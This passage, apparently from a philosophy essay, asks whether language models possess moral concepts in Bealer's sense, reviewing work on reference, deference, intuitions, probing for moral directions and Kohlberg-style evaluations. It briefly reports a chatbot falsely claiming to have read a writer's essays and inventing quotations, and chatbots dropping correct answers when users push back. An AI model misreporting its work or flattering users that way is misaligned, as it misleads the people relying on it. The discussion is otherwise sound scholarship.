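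Nearly everyone is certain that killing for fun is wrong. If they are right, and Martin accepts his conclusion because it seems true to him on reflection, then the model implies that either he does not fully understand the concept or he has not thought about it well enough. We can learn more by asking him to imagine that the victim is his sister, or himself. If he is shocked and changes his mind, he probably understood the concept all along, like Bealer's student who corrected his own mistake about prime numbers.

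But Martin may consider these cases calmly and keep his opinion. He may have plenty of every cognitive quality Bealer lists. He seems to lack sympathy. Bealer could add sympathy to the list, but he would need a reason for thinking that it makes people better judges of what is wrong. Our main reason for thinking so is that sympathetic people reach the verdicts we already accept. Bealer could instead say that Martin lacks a relevant experience, as the woman with the word "chromic" did before she saw gray. That might be true of a Martin who had never loved anyone, but not of every possible Martin.

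Nobody can apply even this much of the model to the case of the doctor who could save five patients, because people disagree about the right answer. Each side could say that the other misunderstands what is right, but could show this only by relying on its own verdict. The woman with the journal did not have this problem, because nobody else used her word. People who argue about right and wrong intend to talk about the same thing, so they cannot settle the matter by each consulting their own concept.

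## Whether a language model trained on moral text has moral concepts at all

Martin plainly has beliefs about wrongness, even if he doesn't fully understand it. It is much less clear that a language model does. A language model is a computer system that learns from text, and it can write about right and wrong as fluently as Martin can.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In the first, a network predicts each word (or part of a word) in an enormous body of text from the words before it. After each attempt, a program slightly adjusts the network's numerical settings so that it predicts better. The text includes books, articles and websites, so the model learns which words tend to go with "wrong", "cruel" and "unfair". In the second stage, the developers train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings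 of its answers. Some developers also write down principles, such as that an answer should not help anyone hurt others, and train the model to prefer answers that follow these principles.

Suppose a user asks such a model whether it would be all right to read a friend's diary, and the model outputs "No, that would be wrong, because she trusts you." The model nominally possesses the concept of being wrong only if it has attitudes, such as beliefs, whose content includes that concept. So we need to know whether the model believes that reading the diary would be wrong. Much of the debate has been about whether the sentence means anything, but the sentence could be meaningful even if the model had no such belief.

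### What the sentence means

The traditional doubt is that nobody could learn what words mean from text alone. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can look up a word, but will find only more unfamiliar words and never learn what any of them stands for. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for a similar reason that a model trained only on text cannot learn meanings. But in a 2022 survey mentioned in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that such a model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

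This doubt is stronger for "apple" than for "wrong". Children can learn about apples by looking at and tasting them, but they can't learn about wrongness that way. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who used "justice" as an example, argued that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and text is full of evidence about those relations. A model can learn from text that theft is usually wrong, that people apologize for what they did wrong, and that an accident can be an excuse.

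Text alone may not be enough to give a model moral concepts. Millière and Buckner point out that in Ned Block's version of conceptual role semantics, a concept's role has to connect what a creature senses with what it does. A model that refuses to write a blackmail letter has something like the human connection between judging an act wrong and avoiding it, but it is hard to say whether the refusal comes from a judgment or is just another pattern of words.

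Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) answer the doubt differently in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends the same words in a text message. His message is about Peano, and is false because Kurt Gödel proved this, while the ants' pattern is not about anyone. Luke knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel, but he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words might get their reference in the same way, since its training text has the same history.

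The argument applies to meaning in general, although their examples are names and nouns, and philosophers disagree about whether "wrong" refers to any property. If "wrong" has a meaning in a community, a newcomer can use it with that meaning without first having an accurate theory of right and wrong.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, showed how a model's output could be meaningful even if the model belongs to no community. They started from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models with libraries and printing presses. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies are still about Shakespeare, though nobody meant to make them. They call the copies' meaning *derivative*. Only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce words with *basic* meaning.

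It is less obvious how a sentence that nobody has written before could have derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. If it turned "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result would be false but meaningful, because the program takes its words from meaningful text and preserves the sentence's structure. They think language models do something similar on a larger scale. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

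On this library view, the sentence about the diary means what it seems to mean, but the model, like a photocopy of a page by Kant, has no beliefs about wrongness and so does not possess the concept even nominally.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also separate meaning from minds. They argue that the ordinary conventions of English apply to a chatbot's sentences, without any assumption about its intentions, and that we need this to explain what goes wrong when chatbots mislead people. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose some of her essays. It output the claim that it was reading every word, then attributed to her lines she had not written. The claim about reading was false, and only a meaningful sentence can be false. Similarly, if a model outputs "I feel guilty about misleading you", the sentence means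 that the model feels guilty, whether or not it does.

Stone and Stojnić leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything by its words, so their view is compatible with any answer about nominal possession.

### Whether there is a belief behind it

Lederman and Mahowald then raised a problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who helped run the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so the model could not have copied its reference.

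A defender of the library view could say that the name refers to someone because of a human's intentions, whether those of the trainers, designers, user or reader. Lederman and Mahowald have doubts about each of these. For instance, two teams might build identical models, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's invented names referred to anything. A simpler explanation is that the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre.

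This explanation counts as evidence of a real intention if *interpretationism* is true. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts its behaviour less accurately than gravity does. But saying that someone buys coffee because they want some explains their behaviour much more simply than describing their cells does. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, not that interpretationism is true.

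Invented names tell us little about moral concepts. If a model invented a word for some unnamed kind of betrayal, it would probably define it in familiar words, and the new word could inherit its meaning from them. But interpretationism applies to moral beliefs directly. To find out whether the model believes that it is wrong to betray a friend's trust, we could ask whether this belief would predict its outputs in many different situations, including new ones. The model might refuse to help someone guess the password to a friend's email, or write a story in which a character who read a friend's diary owes an apology. If the belief predicted such outputs well, and more simply than a description of the network's calculations, an interpretationist would conclude that the model has it. The model would then possess the concept of being wrong nominally, as Martin does.

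Without assuming that theory, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* for the stronger conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. In a 2021 book they had argued that a model's words could refer, but that standard philosophical accounts of reference were too centred on human beings to explain how. They now start from users' ordinary observation that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Answering a question, they say, involves beliefs and intentions, and these involve further attitudes, so we can't accept the observation and reject the rest. If they are right, a model that answers moral questions has moral beliefs, and so possesses moral concepts at least nominally.

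They also reply to two common arguments against this. To the argument that a language model is just a sophisticated autocomplete, they answer that a van Gogh painting is pigment in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* pigment in oil. To the argument that models make bizarre mistakes, they answer that young children do too, and nobody concludes that children have no minds. Both replies are convincing, but they only remove reasons for denying that models have beliefs.

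The observation they start from is easier to question. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and some users felt that it understood them. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), Cappelen and Dever hold that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with today's models. Freire and colleagues object that better performance might only make the illusion stronger. The objection is fair, because someone who doubts that ChatGPT understands questions will not accept that users have *observed* it understanding them.

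We might do better to look for beliefs inside the model. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 for an internal state to count as belief-like:

- It tracks the truth.
- It is logically consistent with the model's other states of this kind.
- Researchers can detect it by the same method in different subject areas.
- The model uses it in producing its outputs.

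Methods for detecting beliefs did not meet this standard at the time. Levinstein and Herrmann trained programs to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, but the programs did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The programs had apparently learned to recognize some feature other than truth that true statements tend to have.

The condition about truth is especially hard to apply to moral beliefs. We can't check whether a state tracks what is wrong without first deciding what is wrong, and Martin believes that killing for fun is not wrong, whether or not he is right. So the evidence for moral beliefs would have to come mainly from the other three conditions. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein found strong reasons to think that models represent things internally, but doubted that these representations amount to beliefs, because a model's outputs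 can change with the wording of a question. If a model approved of reading the diary when asked one way and condemned it when asked another, it would be hard to say which it believed.

In 2025 Chalmers suggested looking for *generalized* propositional attitudes, which resemble beliefs and desires but need not share all the features of the human kind. This could be a sensible research programme, but finding such attitudes would not automatically establish nominal possession, because Bealer's definition requires natural attitudes. The model could possess moral concepts nominally if its states and human beliefs belong to one natural kind, but not if they merely fit a description broad enough to cover both.

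A person may also find it useful to describe a model as having moral beliefs while denying that it really has them. Bealer allowed for something similar when he discussed how we attribute beliefs to animals and small children. On this view, a model has the concept of being wrong only in the sense that a dog has the concept of an owner, which is that we attribute it to them. The comparison is imperfect because we have long described dogs this way, whereas people still disagree about whether it is appropriate to describe models this way.

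### Whether a model can defer

Perhaps a model that learned the word "wrong" from us has our concept, even if it applies the concept badly, just as Burge's patient has his community's concept of arthritis.

But the patient's deference only helps to explain why his belief about his thigh is a belief about *arthritis*, not how he comes to have beliefs at all. Even if a model deferred perfectly, its deference would only help to determine which concepts its attitudes contained, if it had any attitudes.

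Another of Mandelkern and Linzen's examples is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and his words seem to refer to things he has never encountered. This is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so this example too presupposes attitudes that a model may not have.

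Mandelkern and Linzen were mainly answering people who thought that models lacked the contact with the world needed to refer. Since 2023, critics of the appeal to deference have objected instead that models lack the necessary intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses "weak deference" for the view that acquiring a word by interacting with a community is enough. It replies that according to Kripke, one of the founders of this approach to reference, a speaker who borrows a name must also intend to defer. Mandelkern and Linzen had already discussed a modest version of this requirement, on which a speaker needs only the kind of implicit intention a small child has. They left open whether models could have one.

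Philosophers have suggested several things that might do the work of this intention:

- *Training.* According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), which cites Patrick Butlin, a model defers simply by adjusting its use of words to the human usage in its training data.
- *The model's design.* Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, defends a Kripkean account of the names and kind terms that models use. As Millière and Buckner explain it, developers build models to reproduce patterns in human text, and this preserves the link between past and future usage that Kripke's intention was meant to secure.
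- *Nothing.* Jessica Pepp argued in 2025 that words can keep their reference through mechanical repetition, so the intention is unnecessary.

*Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) objects that Koch's strategy is needlessly controversial. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models are connected to human chains of communication but allows that their outputs can be true or false.

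Each of these suggestions might explain why a model's word "wrong" means what ours does, but none implies that the model has anything like the patient's attitude to his doctor. The patient accepts correction because he thinks the doctor knows more about arthritis than he does. Training also brings a model's usage into line with other people's, but it could do this even if the model regarded nobody as an authority.

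A chatbot's replies may look more like the patient's, since it will often apologize and give a new answer when a user objects. But Stone and Stojnić cite research from 2024 in which chatbots frequently gave up correct answers when users challenged them. The patient would not start to believe that arthritis is a disease of the hair just because a stranger told him so. Deference involves some sense of whose opinion to trust. We could test a model for this by checking whether it accepts well-informed corrections and resists ignorant ones, even when the ignorant ones sound more confident. A model that passed would have something closer to the patient's deference than one that agreed with everybody.

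Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, would reject any test of this kind. In his view, using language correctly means taking part in a practice in which people hold each other to what they say. In a conversation with a model, only the human does this, so the model makes no commitments that we could correct. He thinks the same would be true of a more capable model, because what matters is the model's position in the practice, not its behavior. This would be a reason to deny that a model has even a nominal grasp of wrongness. But it conflicts with Bealer's theory, because Bealer held that the woman who used "multigon" in her private journal could understand her word completely, though nobody held her to what she wrote. Fenoglio's requirement is more plausible for making a promise, which gives another person a claim on you, than for having a concept.

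Moral words also raise the question of whom a model should defer to, because the people who wrote its training text disagree about what is wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once and that its words may therefore be indeterminate, though they think the same is true of people on a smaller scale. For a model, the people who rank answers in the second stage of training are the closest equivalent to the doctor a patient defers to about medical words. According to Millière and Buckner, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière think that this stage can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because it rewards factually accurate answers. On moral questions, however, it rewards answers that the raters approve of, so the states it produces might represent what the raters disapprove of rather than what is wrong.

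Models can also influence how people use words. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines how a community's use of words changes once model outputs become part of that use. If people adjusted their use of "wrong" to the outputs they read, and developers trained new models on what those people wrote, people's and models' usage would each depend partly on the other.

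## Whether such a model could possess moral concepts determinately

Suppose a model has a belief about wrongness when it outputs "No, that would be wrong" about reading a friend's diary. It then possesses the concept of wrongness nominally, as Burge's patient possessed the concept of arthritis. To possess it determinately, the model would have to understand it in a way that makes correct and complete verdicts possible, and Bealer requires such verdicts to rest on intuitions.

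### Whether a model could have intuitions

Bealer described an intuition as "a genuine kind of conscious episode". If a model has no conscious episodes, nothing ever seems true to it, so it has no intuitions. That alone doesn't rule out determinate possession, because the definition depends only on what is possible for a thinker or an epistemic counterpart. The tribe that fell asleep, for example, had no intuitions about its bracketed sentences but still understood them.

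But the tribe had intuitions about other things, and surgery would only have given it more, whereas an unconscious model would need something it lacked entirely. Bealer left open the list of cognitive conditions that can improve, so we could try adding consciousness to it. We would then have to say which conscious thinkers understand wrongness as the model does. One possible thinker writes the same sentences as the model because the acts seem wrong to them, while another writes them because that is what people say. Nothing about the unconscious model makes either of them its counterpart. So if a model has no conscious episodes, it probably cannot possess moral concepts determinately on this definition, however good its answers are.

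We cannot tell from the definition whether any model is conscious, and a model's own reports are poor evidence. People often write "it seems to me that", so a model trained on their text would output the phrase whether or not anything seemed true to it.

Perhaps a functional substitute for intuition would do. Bealer did not think that mental attitudes reduce to anything else, but he said that his analysis does not presuppose this and that nearly all of it should be consistent with reductionism. So someone who thinks that an intuition is any state with the right role could apply the definition to a model. The state would have to arise when the model processes a claim, push it towards accepting the claim, and sometimes persist after the model has come to reject it. We could test for persistence by training a model to output that reading a friend's diary is fine, then checking whether the internal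 state that used to lead it to output "wrong" is still active. If so, the state resembles the intuition that the naive truth principle holds, which persists in people who no longer believe it.

Such a state might be enough to distinguish models that understand a concept from models that don't, but it might not give the model itself any evidence. The telepathic guesser was always right and still had no reason to believe its guesses, perhaps because the propositions never seemed true to it. We could use the model's verdicts as evidence, as we use a calculator's results, but only if we had other grounds for trusting them. We can check a calculator by doing the sum ourselves, but we have no similar check on a disputed moral question.

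### Beliefs learned by rote

One of Bealer's examples comes close to describing a language model. He used it to ask whether his definition needed the categorial clause, about intuitions, as well as the noncategorial clause, about beliefs. The categorial clause would be redundant if anyone who could keep absorbing truths about a concept necessarily could also have the right intuitions about it.

He argued that the clause should stay whether or not it is redundant. If it is, it does no harm. If it isn't, someone could learn any number of truths about water and still be unable, even in principle, to have the intuition that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. Nobody would say that this person fully understood the concept.

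He suspected that such people are possible because belief and intuition are partly independent. A person might acquire beliefs by rote, from texts they trust, without those beliefs "finding their way into" their intuitions. They could believe many true sentences and still have gaps or mistakes in what seems true to them, and so understand the concept incompletely or misunderstand it. He added in a note that beliefs closely match intuitions only if the beliefs are based on the intuitions.

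A language model also gets its moral vocabulary, and any moral beliefs it has, from texts. But training differs from learning by rote. A pupil who has memorized only "stealing is wrong" cannot tell whether it is wrong to keep a library book on purpose. Training adjusts a single network to predict an enormous number of sentences, most of which it could not repeat, and the network then produces verdicts on acts that none of those sentences describe.

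Children also learn a lot about right and wrong from what people tell them, and not all of this learning remains rote. Learning is rote when it doesn't guide the learner's verdicts on new cases, so a model trained on text hasn't necessarily learned by rote.

The answer also depends on the concept. No intuition could reveal whether a tree is an elm, so a model with enough true beliefs about elms might come close to understanding the concept. But Bealer held that most of the central propositions of philosophy do not depend on the environment, and that where intuitions are possible, they take priority over beliefs. If propositions about wrongness are also independent of the environment, no number of true beliefs about them could make up for missing or mistaken intuitions.

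### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Someone who has learned a concept by rote can often define it but not use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models for this pattern, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts tested came from literature, game theory and psychology, and included the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time.

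The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit an example so that it did or did not qualify. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when classifying examples, where guessing would have been wrong half the time. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then classified them as not rhyming.

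People's misunderstandings are usually more consistent. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in defining a haiku and in every haiku they write. That is why an examiner can test a person's understanding with a few well-chosen questions. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that the same questions are a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

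To see whether the models had consistent but unusual versions of the concepts, the researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result qualified. They scored the mismatches from 0, for perfect consistency, to 1, for guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. So these models applied the concepts inconsistently, unlike Burge's patient, who kept to one mistaken idea of arthritis until his doctor corrected him.

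If the models possess these concepts at all, the results are evidence of errors in their understanding, though some failures may come from something more like inattention. The results are weaker evidence about whether the models possess the concepts nominally, since inconsistent answers make it harder to say what a model believes. They also don't concern moral concepts. Rhyme depends on sound, and text gives only indirect evidence about sound, while it contains many judgments about right and wrong. The researchers thought that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they supported this with examples rather than scores from human test-takers.

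The researchers also ran the consistency test on two newer models, o1-mini and o3-mini, which work through a problem before answering, and o3-mini did well, scoring only 0.03. But it did badly on another test, in which each model wrote questions related to one it had answered correctly, produced right and slightly wrong answers to them, and then graded those answers. About a third of o3-mini's grades were wrong, a higher share than GPT-4o's. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, which seems too strong, because a person who knows exactly what second cousins are can still make a mistake when working out how two relatives are related.

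All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the error rates may not hold for the models of late 2026. Even if newer models made no such mistakes, a correct definition would not be enough to show that they understood a concept.

### Moral categories inside a model

Two studies from 2026 looked inside language models for the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, January 2026) examined 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half had been trained only to predict text, and the other half were versions of the same models with further training.

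While a model processes a sentence, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. To find a direction for loyalty, for example, the researchers averaged the points for short scenes about disloyalty and subtracted the average for other scenes. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty lay further along that direction than other posts.

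The researchers found such a direction for each of the five concerns in all seven models that had only learned to predict text. They report that each direction ranked a labelled post above another post more than 55 per cent of the time, where chance is 50, though some did only slightly better than chance. Further training strengthened some directions and weakened others, but did not create them. Adding a direction to a model's activity shifted its answers to a questionnaire about moral values in the expected way, and the shift was roughly proportional to the size of the addition in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

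In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (August 2026) studied three smaller models that had only learned to predict text, using 240 moral sentences about six concerns, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Simple programs could separate the two kinds almost perfectly from the models' internal activity. Each program also yielded a direction in that activity, and Reblitz-Richardson measured how alike these directions were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. The moral directions averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six other features, such as tense and grammaticality. So the models represented the moral concerns differently, but the directions had something in common, which formed early in training.

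They may have something other than morality in common. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson had not yet compared them with emotionally charged sentences that are not about morality. The models also showed no sign of the theory's two larger groups of concerns, but the test was too weak to detect them reliably.

Both studies are relevant to nominal possession, since a moral belief would presumably need some internal state that researchers can detect and that the model uses. The shifts in the questionnaire answers are good evidence that the model uses such a state. Neither study gives evidence about gaps or errors in understanding, because a direction can mark sentences about betrayal even if the model's verdicts on them are wrong. Martin, who sees nothing wrong in killing for fun, could separate sentences about killing from sentences about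 cooking as well as anyone.

Newer and larger models probably have similar directions. Yu and colleagues found the clearest separation in one of their smallest models, and Reblitz-Richardson found a similar pattern in models with about one billion and seven billion parameters. More such findings would strengthen the case for nominal possession but would not show whether the models' moral verdicts are correct.

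### Reasons and choices

We can also ask whether a model's explanations of its moral choices fit those choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, March 2026) reports on more than 600 answers to six dilemmas from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. In one dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife but that he can't afford.

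Other language models then rated each answer on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, which runs from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules at stage 4, to universal principles at stage 6. The raters put 86 per cent of the answers at stages 5 and 6. The researchers estimate that only about 20 per cent of people's answers belong there, and about half at stage 4. The average rating also varied little from one dilemma to another. Kasat and colleagues suggest that models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers without going through the development that moral maturity normally requires.

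The models' choices mostly fitted their explanations, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-minded reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. The mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and a large Qwen3 model, both trained to reason at length, so it may shrink further in newer models.

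Kohlberg graded people's reasons, and two people at the same stage could disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug, so it is not obvious how a choice can belong to a stage. The researchers also acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what developers reward in training, and that the rater models may favour the same style because they were trained similarly.

The study is therefore only weak evidence about nominal possession. If a belief about stealing produced a model's outputs, we would expect it to explain both the choice and the reason, but in three of the models the choice and the reason often didn't match. The study is not evidence about errors in understanding, because someone can reason at a high stage, for example by appealing to human dignity, and still reach the wrong conclusion.

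### Whether a better model is the same thinker improved

So far we have considered models as they are, but Bealer's definition is about the verdicts that a thinker, or a counterpart, could reach in better conditions. It may look as if developers test this whenever they release a stronger model. Whether they do depends on how they improved it:

- *More time.* Developers can let the same network work on a question for longer before it answers. Its settings stay the same, so we can reasonably treat this as the same thinker in better conditions, like a person who has a quiet afternoon to think.
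- *Further training.* This changes the settings on which the model's understanding depends. If people rewarded the model for particular moral answers, its use of "wrong" may have changed too. We should assume that its understanding is different unless we have evidence that it isn't.
- *A new and larger network.* This is a different thinker. That doesn't disqualify it, because Bealer allowed a counterpart to take the thinker's place, but a counterpart must be in qualitatively the same epistemic situation and understand the question in the same way. Training on the same text does not guarantee this, just as two pupils can understand the same textbook differently.

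For the last two, we could use the test that worked for the village barber. We would show the old model the new model's reasoning one step at a time and see whether it accepted each step. Since chatbots often give in to a confident user, we would also have to include some faulty steps. If the model accepted those too, we could not use its answers to judge whether the new verdict followed from its old understanding.

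A further problem arises when training favours a verdict. Suppose a company builds five models, each more capable than the last, and rewards all of them for condemning every lie, even one that saves a life. All five condemn the life-saving lie, and on a grid like the one for "multigon" their verdict looks stable. But they agree because of what the company rewarded. If it had rewarded the opposite answer, all five would presumably have approved of the lie, and that verdict would have looked just as stable.

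In Bealer's process, thinkers try to remove the influence of received opinion. These models would have to do so using settings that the rewards had shaped. A verdict has a priori stability only if it would survive every improvement, including any that freed the thinker from this influence, and the company never tried such improvements.

Training two series of models on the same text, rewarding one for condemning the lie and the other for approving of it, would be more informative. If their verdicts converged as the models became more capable, the rewards could not explain it, but either better thinking or the shared text might. A similar doubt applies to people, whose parents reward some moral opinions and punish others, though people sometimes reject what their parents taught them.

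### A case that the training text does not contain

The question about triangles was a good test for the woman with the journal because her earlier entries did not settle it. To test a model in the same way, we need a moral case that its training text does not settle. Here is an invented one.

A clinic can copy a memory from one person's brain to another's. Ben gives his friend Ann his memory of a wedding, and the copy accidentally includes a private conversation. Ann has not recalled the conversation yet, and the clinic can remove it in the morning. That night she deliberately recalls it.

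There are at least two accounts of why it is wrong to read a friend's diary. Perhaps it is wrong to enter something private that belongs to somebody else, or perhaps it is wrong to learn what somebody wants to keep private. Only the second account implies that Ann does something wrong. The copied memory is in her own head, so she does not enter anything of Ben's, but she does learn what he wanted to keep private. The closest familiar case is a letter delivered to the wrong house, but the letter still belongs to somebody else.

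Researchers would have to write the case after the model's training ended, keep it off the internet, and search the training text for anything too similar. They would then ask about Ann in several ways, such as requesting a verdict, advice for her, or an ending to the story. They would also vary details that should not matter, such as the names, and details that should, such as whether Ben said he didn't mind. If the verdict changed with the names but not with Ben's permission, the model would have a gap or an error in its understanding, or would be processing the question badly. If the verdicts formed a steady pattern that held when the model had more time, the model would be more like the woman with the journal.

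Even a steady pattern in the model's moral verdicts would not show that they were true. In the multigon story, we supposed that the word expressed one of two properties, and the right answer followed from which one it was. We cannot settle which acts are morally wrong by making a similar supposition.

People's answers are an unreliable standard, because people can share a moral mistake, and training would pass it on. A model trained on the writings of a society that approved of slavery would probably approve of a newly invented form of bondage, and its answer would match that of the people who wrote the text.

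Agreement is also weak evidence when one party has learned from the other. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that most people are right about Ann. An independent judge, who answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time, agrees with them. The chance that they are right is now:

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97

Now suppose that a model has learned to match people so well that it agrees with them 95 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. When it agrees with them about Ann, the chance that they are right is:

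(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.8

The model's agreement has added no evidence. We might learn more if the model's judgments differed from people's and came with reasons that people then accepted. But then the reasons would be the evidence, and people could assess them without trusting the model.

### Where a model falls

We can now apply the four possible thresholds for trusting a thinker's intuitions to a model that possesses moral concepts at least nominally.

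| Threshold | What the model would need | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Complete possession | The possibility of intuitions that settle questions correctly and completely | Fails if it cannot have intuitions or a substitute for them; otherwise unknown |
| No stable errors, with gaps allowed | Every verdict that would survive all improvements is true | Unknown, and training on people's judgments may pass on their errors |
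| Ordinary mastery | A grip on the core of the concept that guides its use | May pass, but reciting the core is not enough |
| Reliability on elementary cases | Mostly right answers to easy questions, however people ask them | Could pass, and researchers can check |

Ordinary mastery and reliability on elementary cases are the most promising for a model because neither requires intuitions. To master a concept, the model would have to apply it as well as define it, and the seven models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested did badly at applying other concepts. None of the four studies measured reliability on elementary moral questions, since the Heinz dilemma and the others were meant to be hard.

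A model could pass both of these and still be wrong about Ann, or about the doctor who could save five patients by killing one visitor. It may also be harder to tell what the model doesn't understand. Omar left a question blank when no answer seemed true to him, so he could see from the blanks what he didn't know. If a model gives a fluent answer to every question, its gaps, errors and right answers all look the same.
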